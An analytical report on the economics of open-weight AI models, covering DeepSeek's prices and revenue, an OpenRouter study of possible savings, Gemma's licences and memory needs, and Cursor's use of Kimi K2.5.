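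Other hosts' prices offer a partial test. The table gives dollars per million output tokens.

| Model and date | DeepSeek | Cheapest other hosts | Common price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro preview, June 2026 | 0.87 | 1.52 and 1.74 | 2.60 to 4.40 |
| Finished V4-Pro, November 2026 | 3.96 peak, 1.98 off-peak | 0.75 (after an 81% discount) and 1.74 | 3.96 |
| V4.1 Flash, December 2026 | 0.60 off-peak | 0.42 and 0.48 | 1.20 |

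*Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, by TokenMonopoly, compared 15 hosts, and its June prices fit Liang's claim. Baidu came closest to DeepSeek's price but still charged 75% more. However, a host's price can be far above its cost. Fireworks and Parasail both charged exactly $3.48, DeepSeek's old list price, which suggests that they copied it instead of basing their prices on their own costs.

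By November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* listed 17 hosts. Many charged DeepSeek's new peak price of $3.96, but several charged less, two of them less than DeepSeek's off-peak price. The one at $1.74 charged exactly 44% of DeepSeek's peak rates for input and output, so it too probably based its prices on DeepSeek's, although it charged about a third more than DeepSeek's peak rate for cached input.

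Comparing output prices alone can mislead. The host with the most V4-Pro traffic on OpenRouter charged $5.00 per million output tokens but only $0.25 per million input tokens, compared with DeepSeek's peak input price of $1.32. A customer with 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens would pay that host $187.50, or DeepSeek $316.80 at peak and $158.40 off-peak. If four-fifths of the input is cached, DeepSeek is cheaper even at peak, at about $164 compared with the host's $173. That host was also the fastest on the list, which may matter more to its customers than these price differences.

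Newer prices are stronger evidence against Liang's position. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, and 25 hosts offered it by December, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Merge's catalogue page, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists two of them, Pareto and Luminal, at lower prices than DeepSeek's for input, output and cached input, with no discount marked.

Other companies can therefore sell DeepSeek's models for less than DeepSeek does. It is less certain that they can run them as cheaply, since a new host may sell at a loss to win customers or save money by compressing the weights further. DeepSeek also raised its price. The host that charges $1.74 for V4-Pro undercuts DeepSeek today, but that would have been twice DeepSeek's price in July. Huxiu noted in August that the increase gave other hosts more room for profit and left Liang's claim in doubt.

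### What DeepSeek earns

DeepSeek's revenue was about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The Information reported the figure, and LatePost repeated it in *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article about Moonshot's plans for a stock-market listing. At the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's price lists, the seven-month revenue is about $70 million, equivalent to about $120 million a year.

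Liang told the investors that DeepSeek might earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and that about $1 billion a year would cover all its costs, including research. The August price rise came after the seven months and could bring revenue closer to those amounts if customers stay. Liang expected them to stay, arguing that demand hardly changes when the price doubles. But other hosts charge less, so DeepSeek's own service is less likely to keep its customers, even if total use of its models holds up.

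For now, investors are paying for most of the research behind the free weights. They put in 50 billion yuan, about a hundred times DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer that publishes its main models under the MIT licence, earned more, with revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. According to Huxiu, nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. Those customers could have downloaded the weights for free, but they paid Zhipu to set them up.

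### Where the app and the weights spread

DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's download charts in 140 countries soon after its launch, according to Peking University BiMBA's *To Grasp True Demand, We Must First Recognize the Profound Shifts* (2025). Downloads are a better measure of curiosity than of lasting use, which Microsoft's usage estimates reflect more closely. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

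OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek faced less competition there. A large market share can still mean few users, since AI use is low in Cuba and Belarus. In poorer countries, price probably mattered most, because DeepSeek's app has no subscription fee.

None of this required open weights. The app runs on DeepSeek's servers and would have worked the same way if the weights were private. Figures on app use also exclude use of the weights elsewhere, such as when a bank runs V4-Pro on its own machines or a software company buys access to it from Fireworks. Comparable country figures for the weights are hard to produce, because DeepSeek receives no usage data from downloaded copies and one host can serve customers all over the world.

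Most of the evidence on the weights is therefore about companies. The hosts of V4-Pro include Baidu and Alibaba in China and Together, Fireworks and DigitalOcean in the United States. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and published the resulting model.

Microsoft treated DeepSeek's app and its weights differently. It began offering R1 on its cloud in January 2025, within days of the model's release. That May, its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that Microsoft did not let employees use the DeepSeek app because of the risk that data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would shape the answers. By running the weights itself, Microsoft could keep the data on its own servers and modify the model.

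In the transcript, Liang recalls investors' worry that Tencent, with far more users, would run the same weights in its own chatbot and take DeepSeek's audience. He says Tencent did not take that audience in 2025, but he also describes the app's users as purely a cost for now.

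## The OpenRouter study: possible savings and why most buyers forgo them

Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it, but in 2025 buyers spent most of their money on closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated what that choice cost buyers. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion for 2025, about 70% of what they expected businesses to spend on model APIs that year. Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and Yue at Georgia Tech.

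### Usage and prices in mid-2025

Nobody has complete figures on model use, because closed developers keep theirs private and no one counts what companies run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue used OpenRouter because its customers can buy open and closed models through one account. For each day from May to September 2025, they recorded how many tokens each model read and wrote, which hosts offered it and what those hosts charged. They estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by price, using the lowest price when hosts charged different amounts for the same model.

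Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models.

Open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, on an average weighted by use. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, 83% as high on a programming test, and 97% as high on a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

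After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models still received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones. They present this only as a correlation, since a developer's reputation or the reliability of its service could also affect use.

### When an open model beats a closed one

For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models with an open rival that had a higher score on a benchmark, or standard test, and a lower price per token. They repeated the comparison for four benchmarks. Because each website names models differently, they first matched the names with software, then checked the most-used models and the doubtful matches by hand.

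One such pair was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's open Qwen 235B. Qwen scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and also did better on programming. It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

On average across the four benchmarks, 92% of closed models had a better and cheaper open rival, and those closed models processed 79% of all closed-model tokens. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all popular at the time.

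Nagle and Yue then simulated moving all those tokens to open models. Where several open models qualified, they tried three rules for choosing one: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price. On average across all the rules and benchmarks, the price fell 71%, from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and scores rose by 14%.

### From $49 million to $24.8 billion

The estimate for the whole market takes four steps:

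1. OpenRouter's customers spent $49 million in the 14 weeks of the simulation, which comes to $182 million over a full year.
2. The three rules and four benchmarks give twelve results, with price cuts from 57.4% to 84.6%. Nagle and Yue use 57.4%, 70.6% and 80.0% as their low, middle and high rates. At the middle rate, OpenRouter's customers would save $128 million a year.
3. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has put money into OpenRouter, surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies. It estimated that businesses spent $3.5 billion on model APIs in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue fitted an exponential curve to those two figures. The curve gives $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025, and so $35.1 billion for the year.
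4. Applying the middle rate of 70.6% to $35.1 billion gives $24.8 billion.

The low and high rates give savings of $20.1 billion and $28.1 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market at $42.7 billion from Google's token counts and at $60.4 billion from OpenAI's API revenue. Applying the high rate to the $60.4 billion market raises the saving to $48.3 billion. They call these order-of-magnitude estimates.

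The third step is the weakest. About three-quarters of the assumed spending falls in a half-year that Menlo had not yet surveyed, and on the fitted curve, spending grows tenfold a year. In an appendix, Nagle and Yue fit two other curves to the same figures. A straight line gives a market of $21.2 billion, which would cut the saving to $15.0 billion, but it implies negative spending in early 2024. A power-law curve, which grows more slowly than an exponential, avoids that flaw and gives a market of $24.9 billion and a saving of $17.6 billion, a saving estimate as defensible as the preferred one.

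The simulation also holds prices fixed. If most closed-model customers switched to open models at once, hosts would need many more chips and could charge more for a time. Closed developers would probably cut their prices, and customers could then save without switching to open models. Some could already have saved in 2025 by switching to newer closed models, which were often better and cheaper than the ones they used.

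For that reason, another of the study's results is a better measure of what open weights were worth in 2025. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models across the market would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. This is close to the (*p* − *c*) × *V* part of the formula for a user's gain, since it compares the open model with the best alternative and counts only the tokens people bought.

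### How extra tokens change a price comparison

Nagle and Yue assumed that an open model would need as many tokens as the closed model it replaced. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text as output. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared models in mid-2025 and found that open ones generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions.

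The difference was largest on questions that need no reasoning, such as naming the capital of Australia, where most open models used about four times as many tokens as the most efficient closed ones. It was smaller on mathematics and logic puzzles. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, however, used very few tokens. On one problem about apple trees, it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104. So long answers come from how a developer trains a model, not from publishing the weights.

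The test set had only five knowledge questions, six mathematics problems and a few puzzles. It included no long tasks, such as repairing a program.

The effect on cost depends on how much of the bill is for output. In the invented example below, the closed model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the open model costs one fifth as much. One job is a short question with 1,000 input tokens, and the other is a long document with 100,000. Both need 2,000 output tokens from the closed model.

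| Cost of 1,000 requests | Short question | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $22.00 | $220 |
| Open model, same output | $4.40 | $44 |
| Open model, 1.5 times the output | $6.40 | $46 |
| Open model, 4 times the output | $16.40 | $56 |
| Open model, 10 times the output | $40.40 | $80 |

If the open model produces four times as much output as the closed model, it saves only a quarter on the short question but still saves three-quarters on the long document. If it produces ten times as much, it costs nearly twice as much as the closed model on the short question.

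Under the $24.8 billion estimate, buyers would still spend $10.3 billion after switching. If extra tokens doubled that bill, the saving would fall to $14.5 billion, and if they raised it to about 3.4 times as much, the saving would disappear. This calculation overstates the effect of extra tokens, because the input stays the same length and part of the $10.3 billion pays for closed models that buyers would keep using. But some of the switches would add a lot of output. R1, which reasons at length, is among the open models that most often beat closed ones in the study, while GPT-4o-mini, one of the models it would replace, answers directly.

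Token use still matters for recent models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, generated 150 million tokens in one set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its output tokens cost $10 per million, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5's (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its output for the tests would therefore cost $1,500, compared with $1,740 for a model with Opus's price and the median token count, so a 50% lower price per token would save only 14%.

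### Unusual customers and narrow tests

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market. Its customers chose a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than most buyers to try an open one. Nagle and Yue argue that their estimate of the possible savings is therefore too low, since buyers elsewhere would use open models even less.

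That is plausible for companies that have only ever had an account with OpenAI, but the data also omit companies that run open models themselves or buy directly from a host. Nagle and Yue reply that large customers of closed developers are missing too, though they cannot say which group is bigger. Large customers may negotiate discounts on closed models, in which case they would save less by leaving than the listed prices suggest.

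The benchmarks are a more serious problem. An open model counts as better if it scores higher on just one of the four tests, even if it scores lower on the other three. The programming test uses competition puzzles, which have little in common with finding a fault in a large company's code. Yet programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, according to Dataconomy. Someone who paid more for Claude Sonnet 4 that summer may have known from experience that it made fewer mistakes in their own code.

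### Why buyers chose closed models

Nagle and Yue suggest that some buyers had good reasons to use closed models that price and benchmarks do not capture. Closed models may be safer, make up fewer facts or write in a better style. Switching models also takes work, and an established supplier gives the customer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong, which a small host may not.

Other buyers may have lacked information. New models come out so often that a company can easily miss a better one. A manager who picks a famous supplier is also unlikely to be blamed if the project fails. Nagle and Yue also met companies that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. Some feared that foreign agents could intercept their questions to a Chinese model even if the companies ran it on their own machines.

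The study cannot show whether buyers were paying for reliability or were misinformed. If they were misinformed, they could save much of the $24.8 billion once they learned more, but if they were paying for reliability, most of it bought something they wanted.

### Open models' share by late 2026

Buyers on OpenRouter soon shifted to open-weight models. These models' share of tokens rose from about 21% in the summer of 2025 to 69% by mid-2026, according to Tunguz's count in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Better information alone can't explain such a fast rise, because the open models had also improved.

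The best-known figure for this change combines two different measurements. RedMonk cites it as growth in Chinese open-weight models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter from 4.5% to 63%. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, traces the 4.5% to a CNBC investigation published on 7 July 2026, which reported it as Chinese models' share of enterprise tokens in the first half of 2025. The highest weekly share CNBC found was 46%. The 63% is an estimate by the investment site GuruFocus for US companies in the first week of July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

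The claim therefore compares a six-month average from one source with a single week from another. Both sources also sort models by country, and Chinese companies sell closed models too. The share has clearly grown, since GuruFocus puts it at less than 10% a year earlier and Bloomberg found about 60% later in July.

Chinese models have kept roughly half of OpenRouter's traffic since then. In the week to 22 November, they processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53% (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). For a week in October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, out of 172 trillion. Other countries are unlikely to account for the remaining 66 trillion, so these counts probably include only the most popular models, and the real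 Chinese share may be higher.

Token shares exaggerate how much work open models do. Some of the tokens came from developer tools that offered the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 for free as a promotion. And if open models use twice as many tokens per task as closed models, a 69% share of tokens is only about 53% of the tasks.

Their share of spending is even smaller. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of all spending, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Its average token therefore brought in about seven times as much as the average token from other developers. The shift to cheap models also affects OpenRouter, which takes a fee of about 5% of what customers spend. Its income per token has fallen by about 60%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

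Adoption of open models is much lower among ordinary businesses than on OpenRouter. In July 2026, 6.1% of companies that spent money on AI paid for a platform offering open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). That count leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

### How far open models trail

Nagle and Yue found that open models were catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score, and a year later it took 13 weeks.

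The gap in 2026 is about the same as it was then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first reached a score and when the weights of a model with the same score became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95.

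On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

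Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores on its index is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, adds that many of the closed models' most impressive improvements do not show up on public benchmarks. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

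The lead that closed models hold can change within weeks. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison noted that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

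### What the gap does to earnings

Even a lag of three or four months determines which jobs are cheaper to do with an open model. In an invented example, a closed model does a job for $2 and fails 10% of the time, while an open model does it for $0.50 and fails 20% of the time. If each failure costs $5 of an employee's time, the job costs $2.50 on average with the closed model and $1.50 with the open one. If each failure costs $50, the closed model is cheaper, at $7.00 compared with $10.50. The two models cost the same when a failure costs $15, which is the $1.50 saved on each job divided by the 10-percentage-point difference in failure rates.

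So open models do best where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will gain share in repetitive automation, such as routine office processes. Closed models keep the jobs where a mistake would do serious harm and the jobs no open model can do yet. Customers pay the most for these jobs.

When an open model becomes good enough for a job, the price of that job falls. Interconnects describes closed models moving on to more valuable tasks while open models make the older tasks much cheaper. Buyers get most of the gain because competition from closed models and other hosts limits what the open model's developer can charge.

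A developer can delay competition from other hosts by selling access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. Until then, no other host had the model, but Moonshot still had to compete with closed models. It charged the same price as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Interconnects expects businesses built around open models to earn more in total than the leading closed laboratories, but with the revenue split among many more companies. Much of it would go to companies that host the models or build products with them, rather than to the models' developers.

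## Gemma: what weights are worth to an individual

Most people who use AI at home pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so cheaper tokens do little for them. Open weights can benefit them in other ways, as with Gemma, a family of small models that Google has published since February 2024. The models run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards.

Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio download a model and open a chat window. Google's own app, AI Edge Gallery, came to newer Macs in June 2026 and runs Gemma entirely offline, according to *Google’s new Mac app keeps your AI chats off the internet* (Pandey, 2026). A programmer can also turn a computer into a small server that coding tools use as if it were OpenAI's API. Google provides a program for this that keeps the earlier part of a conversation in memory to avoid processing it again.

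It is hard to tell how many people do any of this. Google counted 150 million downloads of Gemma 4 by June 2026, but one person may download several sizes, and companies' servers fetch the same files repeatedly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, about half of those who named tools for managing AI agents used Ollama, but that group is too specialised to represent the public.

### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

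Google released Gemma 3 and earlier versions under its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*. The terms allow commercial use, and Google claims no rights in what the models write. But Google may restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy, including fine-tuned ones. Users must also follow the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google may update "from time to time".

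The original terms also required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version of Gemma. Willison (2024) disliked that clause because an update can break carefully tested prompts. Google had dropped it by April 2024.

Google has no obvious way to remotely restrict a copy on a home computer. The weights are a file of numbers, and the program that reads them often comes from someone else and works offline. The clause is easier to enforce when Gemma runs in a cloud, especially Google's own. Even so, a business that builds on Gemma 3 has to accept that Google can act on its own reasonable belief, without a court's finding.

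Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026 under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). The licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", with no list of forbidden uses and no clause allowing remote restriction. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as a way to make developers' rights clearer. Google probably had a competitive reason too, since OpenAI had chosen the same licence for its gpt-oss models eight months earlier.

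The move to the Apache licence made little practical difference to hobbyists who only chat with the model at home. Those who publish a fine-tuned version no longer have to impose Google's rules on everyone who downloads it. They only have to include the Apache licence, keep the existing notices and mark the changed files.

A freelancer gains more from Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence. Suppose a programmer fine-tunes Gemma 3 for a dental practice and hands over the weights. Their contract must include Google's restrictions as an enforceable term, so the practice has to follow a policy that Google can change later. With Gemma 4, the programmer instead includes a standard licence that the practice's lawyer probably knows. Gemma 3's terms also cover any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma, a rule that Apache 2.0 doesn't have.

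The old terms treat access through a website as distribution, so a small firm with a Gemma 3 chatbot on its site must write Google's restrictions into its own terms of use. Apache's conditions apply when someone passes on copies of the model, so they don't apply to a firm whose customers only send questions to a chatbot. Apache also expressly licenses the Google patents that the model needs, but the firm loses that licence if it sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. Neither licence includes a warranty.

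Firms that already use Gemma 3 remain under the old terms unless they move to Gemma 4.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up follows from two numbers:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Storing 12 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes 24 gigabytes. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take 6 gigabytes. The table compares these figures with Google's estimates for Gemma 4 12B.

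| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Weights alone | Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 24 GB | 26.7 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 12 GB | 13.4 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 GB | 6.7 GB |

Google adds 20% for other things the computer has to load. It also appears to count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones, so its estimates are only about 11% above the simple sums.

Storing a weight in fewer bits means rounding it. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. To make the best use of those 16, compression programs divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scaling factor. Suppose the factor for one block is 0.02. A weight of 0.073 is 3.65 times that, so the program stores 4, and the weight becomes 4 × 0.02, or 0.08, when the model runs. In Q4_0, a common format, each block has 32 weights and a 16-bit factor. The factor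 adds half a bit per weight, so the 12-billion-parameter file is about 6.75 gigabytes instead of 6.

Billions of small rounding errors can make a model's answers worse. Google reduces this effect by simulating the rounding during training, so the model learns to compensate for it. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that this gives better quality than compressing the model only after training. In the versions for phones, Google stores some parts at only two bits and keeps the core reasoning layers at higher precision.

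Compression also makes the model faster, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for each token. A laptop that can read 120 gigabytes a second can write at most 5 tokens a second with the 24-gigabyte version and 20 with the 6-gigabyte one.

The model also needs memory for the conversation, because it stores data about every earlier token. University of Virginia Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* estimates that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes 7.2 gigabytes at four bits, and that the conversation adds 0.8 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens, 6.4 at 32,000 and 25.6 at 128,000. A computer with enough memory for a question about a short report may therefore not have enough for one about a whole novel. The estimates for long texts are probably too high, since most of Gemma 3's layers use only the last 1,024 tokens and good software can discard those layers'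 data about earlier ones.

Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says the model will run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit version does not fit, and the 8-bit version leaves less than 3 gigabytes for everything else, so most owners of such laptops need the 4-bit version. Buying more memory has become expensive. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) attributes the soaring prices to the AI boom and notes that Google contributed to it.

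People whose computers have more memory can choose between two larger models. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs 17.5 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The 26-billion-parameter version needs 14.4 gigabytes but uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token, so it may well generate text faster than the 12-billion-parameter model.

### How far home computers trail the best models

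Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single top gaming card match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost just under $2,500 on its own. The estimate dates from 15 August 2025, before the release of Gemma 4 and all the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes no later update.

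Epoch first worked out how large a model each card could hold. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for software. That left room for about 40 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 27 billion on its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Epoch then collected the scores of the best open models within those limits and of the best models overall. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average delay between the lines.

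The delay was 7.4 months on GPQA, the science test that Nagle and Yue also used, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% the following July. On Artificial Analysis' main index, which includes both tests, the delay was 6.3 months.

The gap was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. That may be the best guide for a home user, because a developer cannot prepare a model for questions it has not seen. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. But the gap on LM Arena was closing, because the small models' ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models overall.

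The allowance of 8,000 tokens was low even in 2025. Epoch notes that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 15 gigabytes of memory. By the same calculation, the largest model an RTX 5090 could run would then have about 25 billion parameters, not 40 billion. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would be limited to a still smaller model.

Models for home computers have kept improving since then. *The Hardware Stood Still* cites a comparison by Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, of the best open-weight models that fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026, while the best model's score on one index rose from 10 to 47. The comparison does not show whether the delay changed, because closed models improved too.

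### When a home computer saves money

To illustrate with round prices, a $2,000 computer costs as much as 100 months of a $20-a-month subscription, not counting electricity or differences in quality. That is more than eight years, longer than many people keep a computer.

Electricity adds to the time needed to recover the computer's price. A computer that draws 100 watts for two hours a day while running the model uses 6 kilowatt-hours a month, which cost $1.20 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The owner then saves $18.80 a month and needs 106 months to recover the price. A computer that draws 400 watts for eight hours a day uses $19.20 of electricity a month, which cancels nearly all of the $20 saving.

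Subscribers also get a better model, and the difference was large on imec's coding tasks. If a freelancer who charges $40 an hour loses half an hour a month to the weaker model's mistakes, the lost time costs as much as the subscription.

People who do not want a subscription can also buy tokens from a host, which keeps its machines busier than a household can. DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash is $0.60 per million output tokens, so $2,000 buys 3.3 billion of them, excluding input costs. A home computer that generates 20 tokens a second would have to run non-stop for more than five years to produce as many.

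Someone who already owns a suitable computer can still save money by running a model at home. If a small model does the job well enough, they can cancel their subscription and pay only for electricity. Someone who needs a new computer anyway should count only the cost of the extra memory. If the extra memory costs $400, a light user recovers that in about 21 months. A five-person office that shares one $2,000 machine instead of paying for five subscriptions recovers the price in 20 months, provided the machine can handle everyone's use.

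### Privacy, modification and keeping a version

A single $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, so the price saving in the formula for a user's gain can't exceed that. For most individuals who would have to buy a computer, the value of control has to justify the purchase.

An offline model can be valuable to a therapist who wants summaries of session notes, or to a journalist with a confidential source, because the text never has to leave the computer. But even when the model runs locally, the program using it may send data elsewhere. A coding tool, for example, may search the web or send usage reports to its maker. Offline use also helps people who work on ships, on trains or in places with poor connections.

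Memory limits how far people can modify a model at home. Common methods of full fine-tuning need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 192 gigabytes for a 12-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. A novelist with a good graphics card could use it to train Gemma to write in a particular style. Someone who only wants shorter answers can just ask for them in the prompt.

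The protests over GPT-4o are evidence that people also value permanence. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected, some describing GPT-4o as a friend or a writing partner, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested and petitioned again, but OpenAI retired it as planned.

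These users wanted one particular version, even though its successor scored higher on benchmarks. They were a small share of ChatGPT's users, but the service had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The protests do not show how much they would have paid to keep the model. The weights alone might not have helped them. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, but it is probably too large for a home computer, so most of them would have needed someone else to host it.

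Permanence also has a drawback. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged delusions and suicides, and OpenAI could withdraw the model. Google cannot withdraw a copy of Gemma from someone's laptop, so the owner has to find and fix its faults without Google's help.

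## Cursor and Kimi K2.5: a product built on another company's weights

A company with enough computing power can change a model far more than a novelist with one graphics card can. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the AI code editor Cursor, is a well-documented example. It lets customers choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and also sells its own line, Composer. In an April 2026 letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) said Cursor had more than one million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers.

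### How the base model became known

Anysphere released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining is further general training of an existing model, so a specialist could tell that Composer 2 had a base model, but the post does not name it.

A developer who posts as Fynn identified the underlying model within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn passed the editor's traffic through a program that displays each message and found the internal name of Cursor's model, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published in January. "rl" refers to reinforcement learning, the second stage of Cursor's training. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

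Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the finding on 20 March. In posts that Dataconomy reproduced, he wrote that Cursor was following the licence and that only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 had gone into the base model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor the same day and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

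The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5. It cites a web page that the team consulted on 24 March, so the team finished this version after Fynn's discovery.

### Did Cursor have to display Kimi's name?

Moonshot published K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition, which it had introduced with K2 in July 2025. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* reproduces the K2 text, and K2.5's differs only in the name. The condition covers any commercial product that uses the model "(or any derivative works thereof)" and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The product's owner must "prominently display" "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface. The condition does not require the owner to pay a fee or publish its changes.

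Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but its revenue was well over the threshold. Anysphere announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or $83 million a month. In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the annualised figure was about $2 billion, or $167 million a month.

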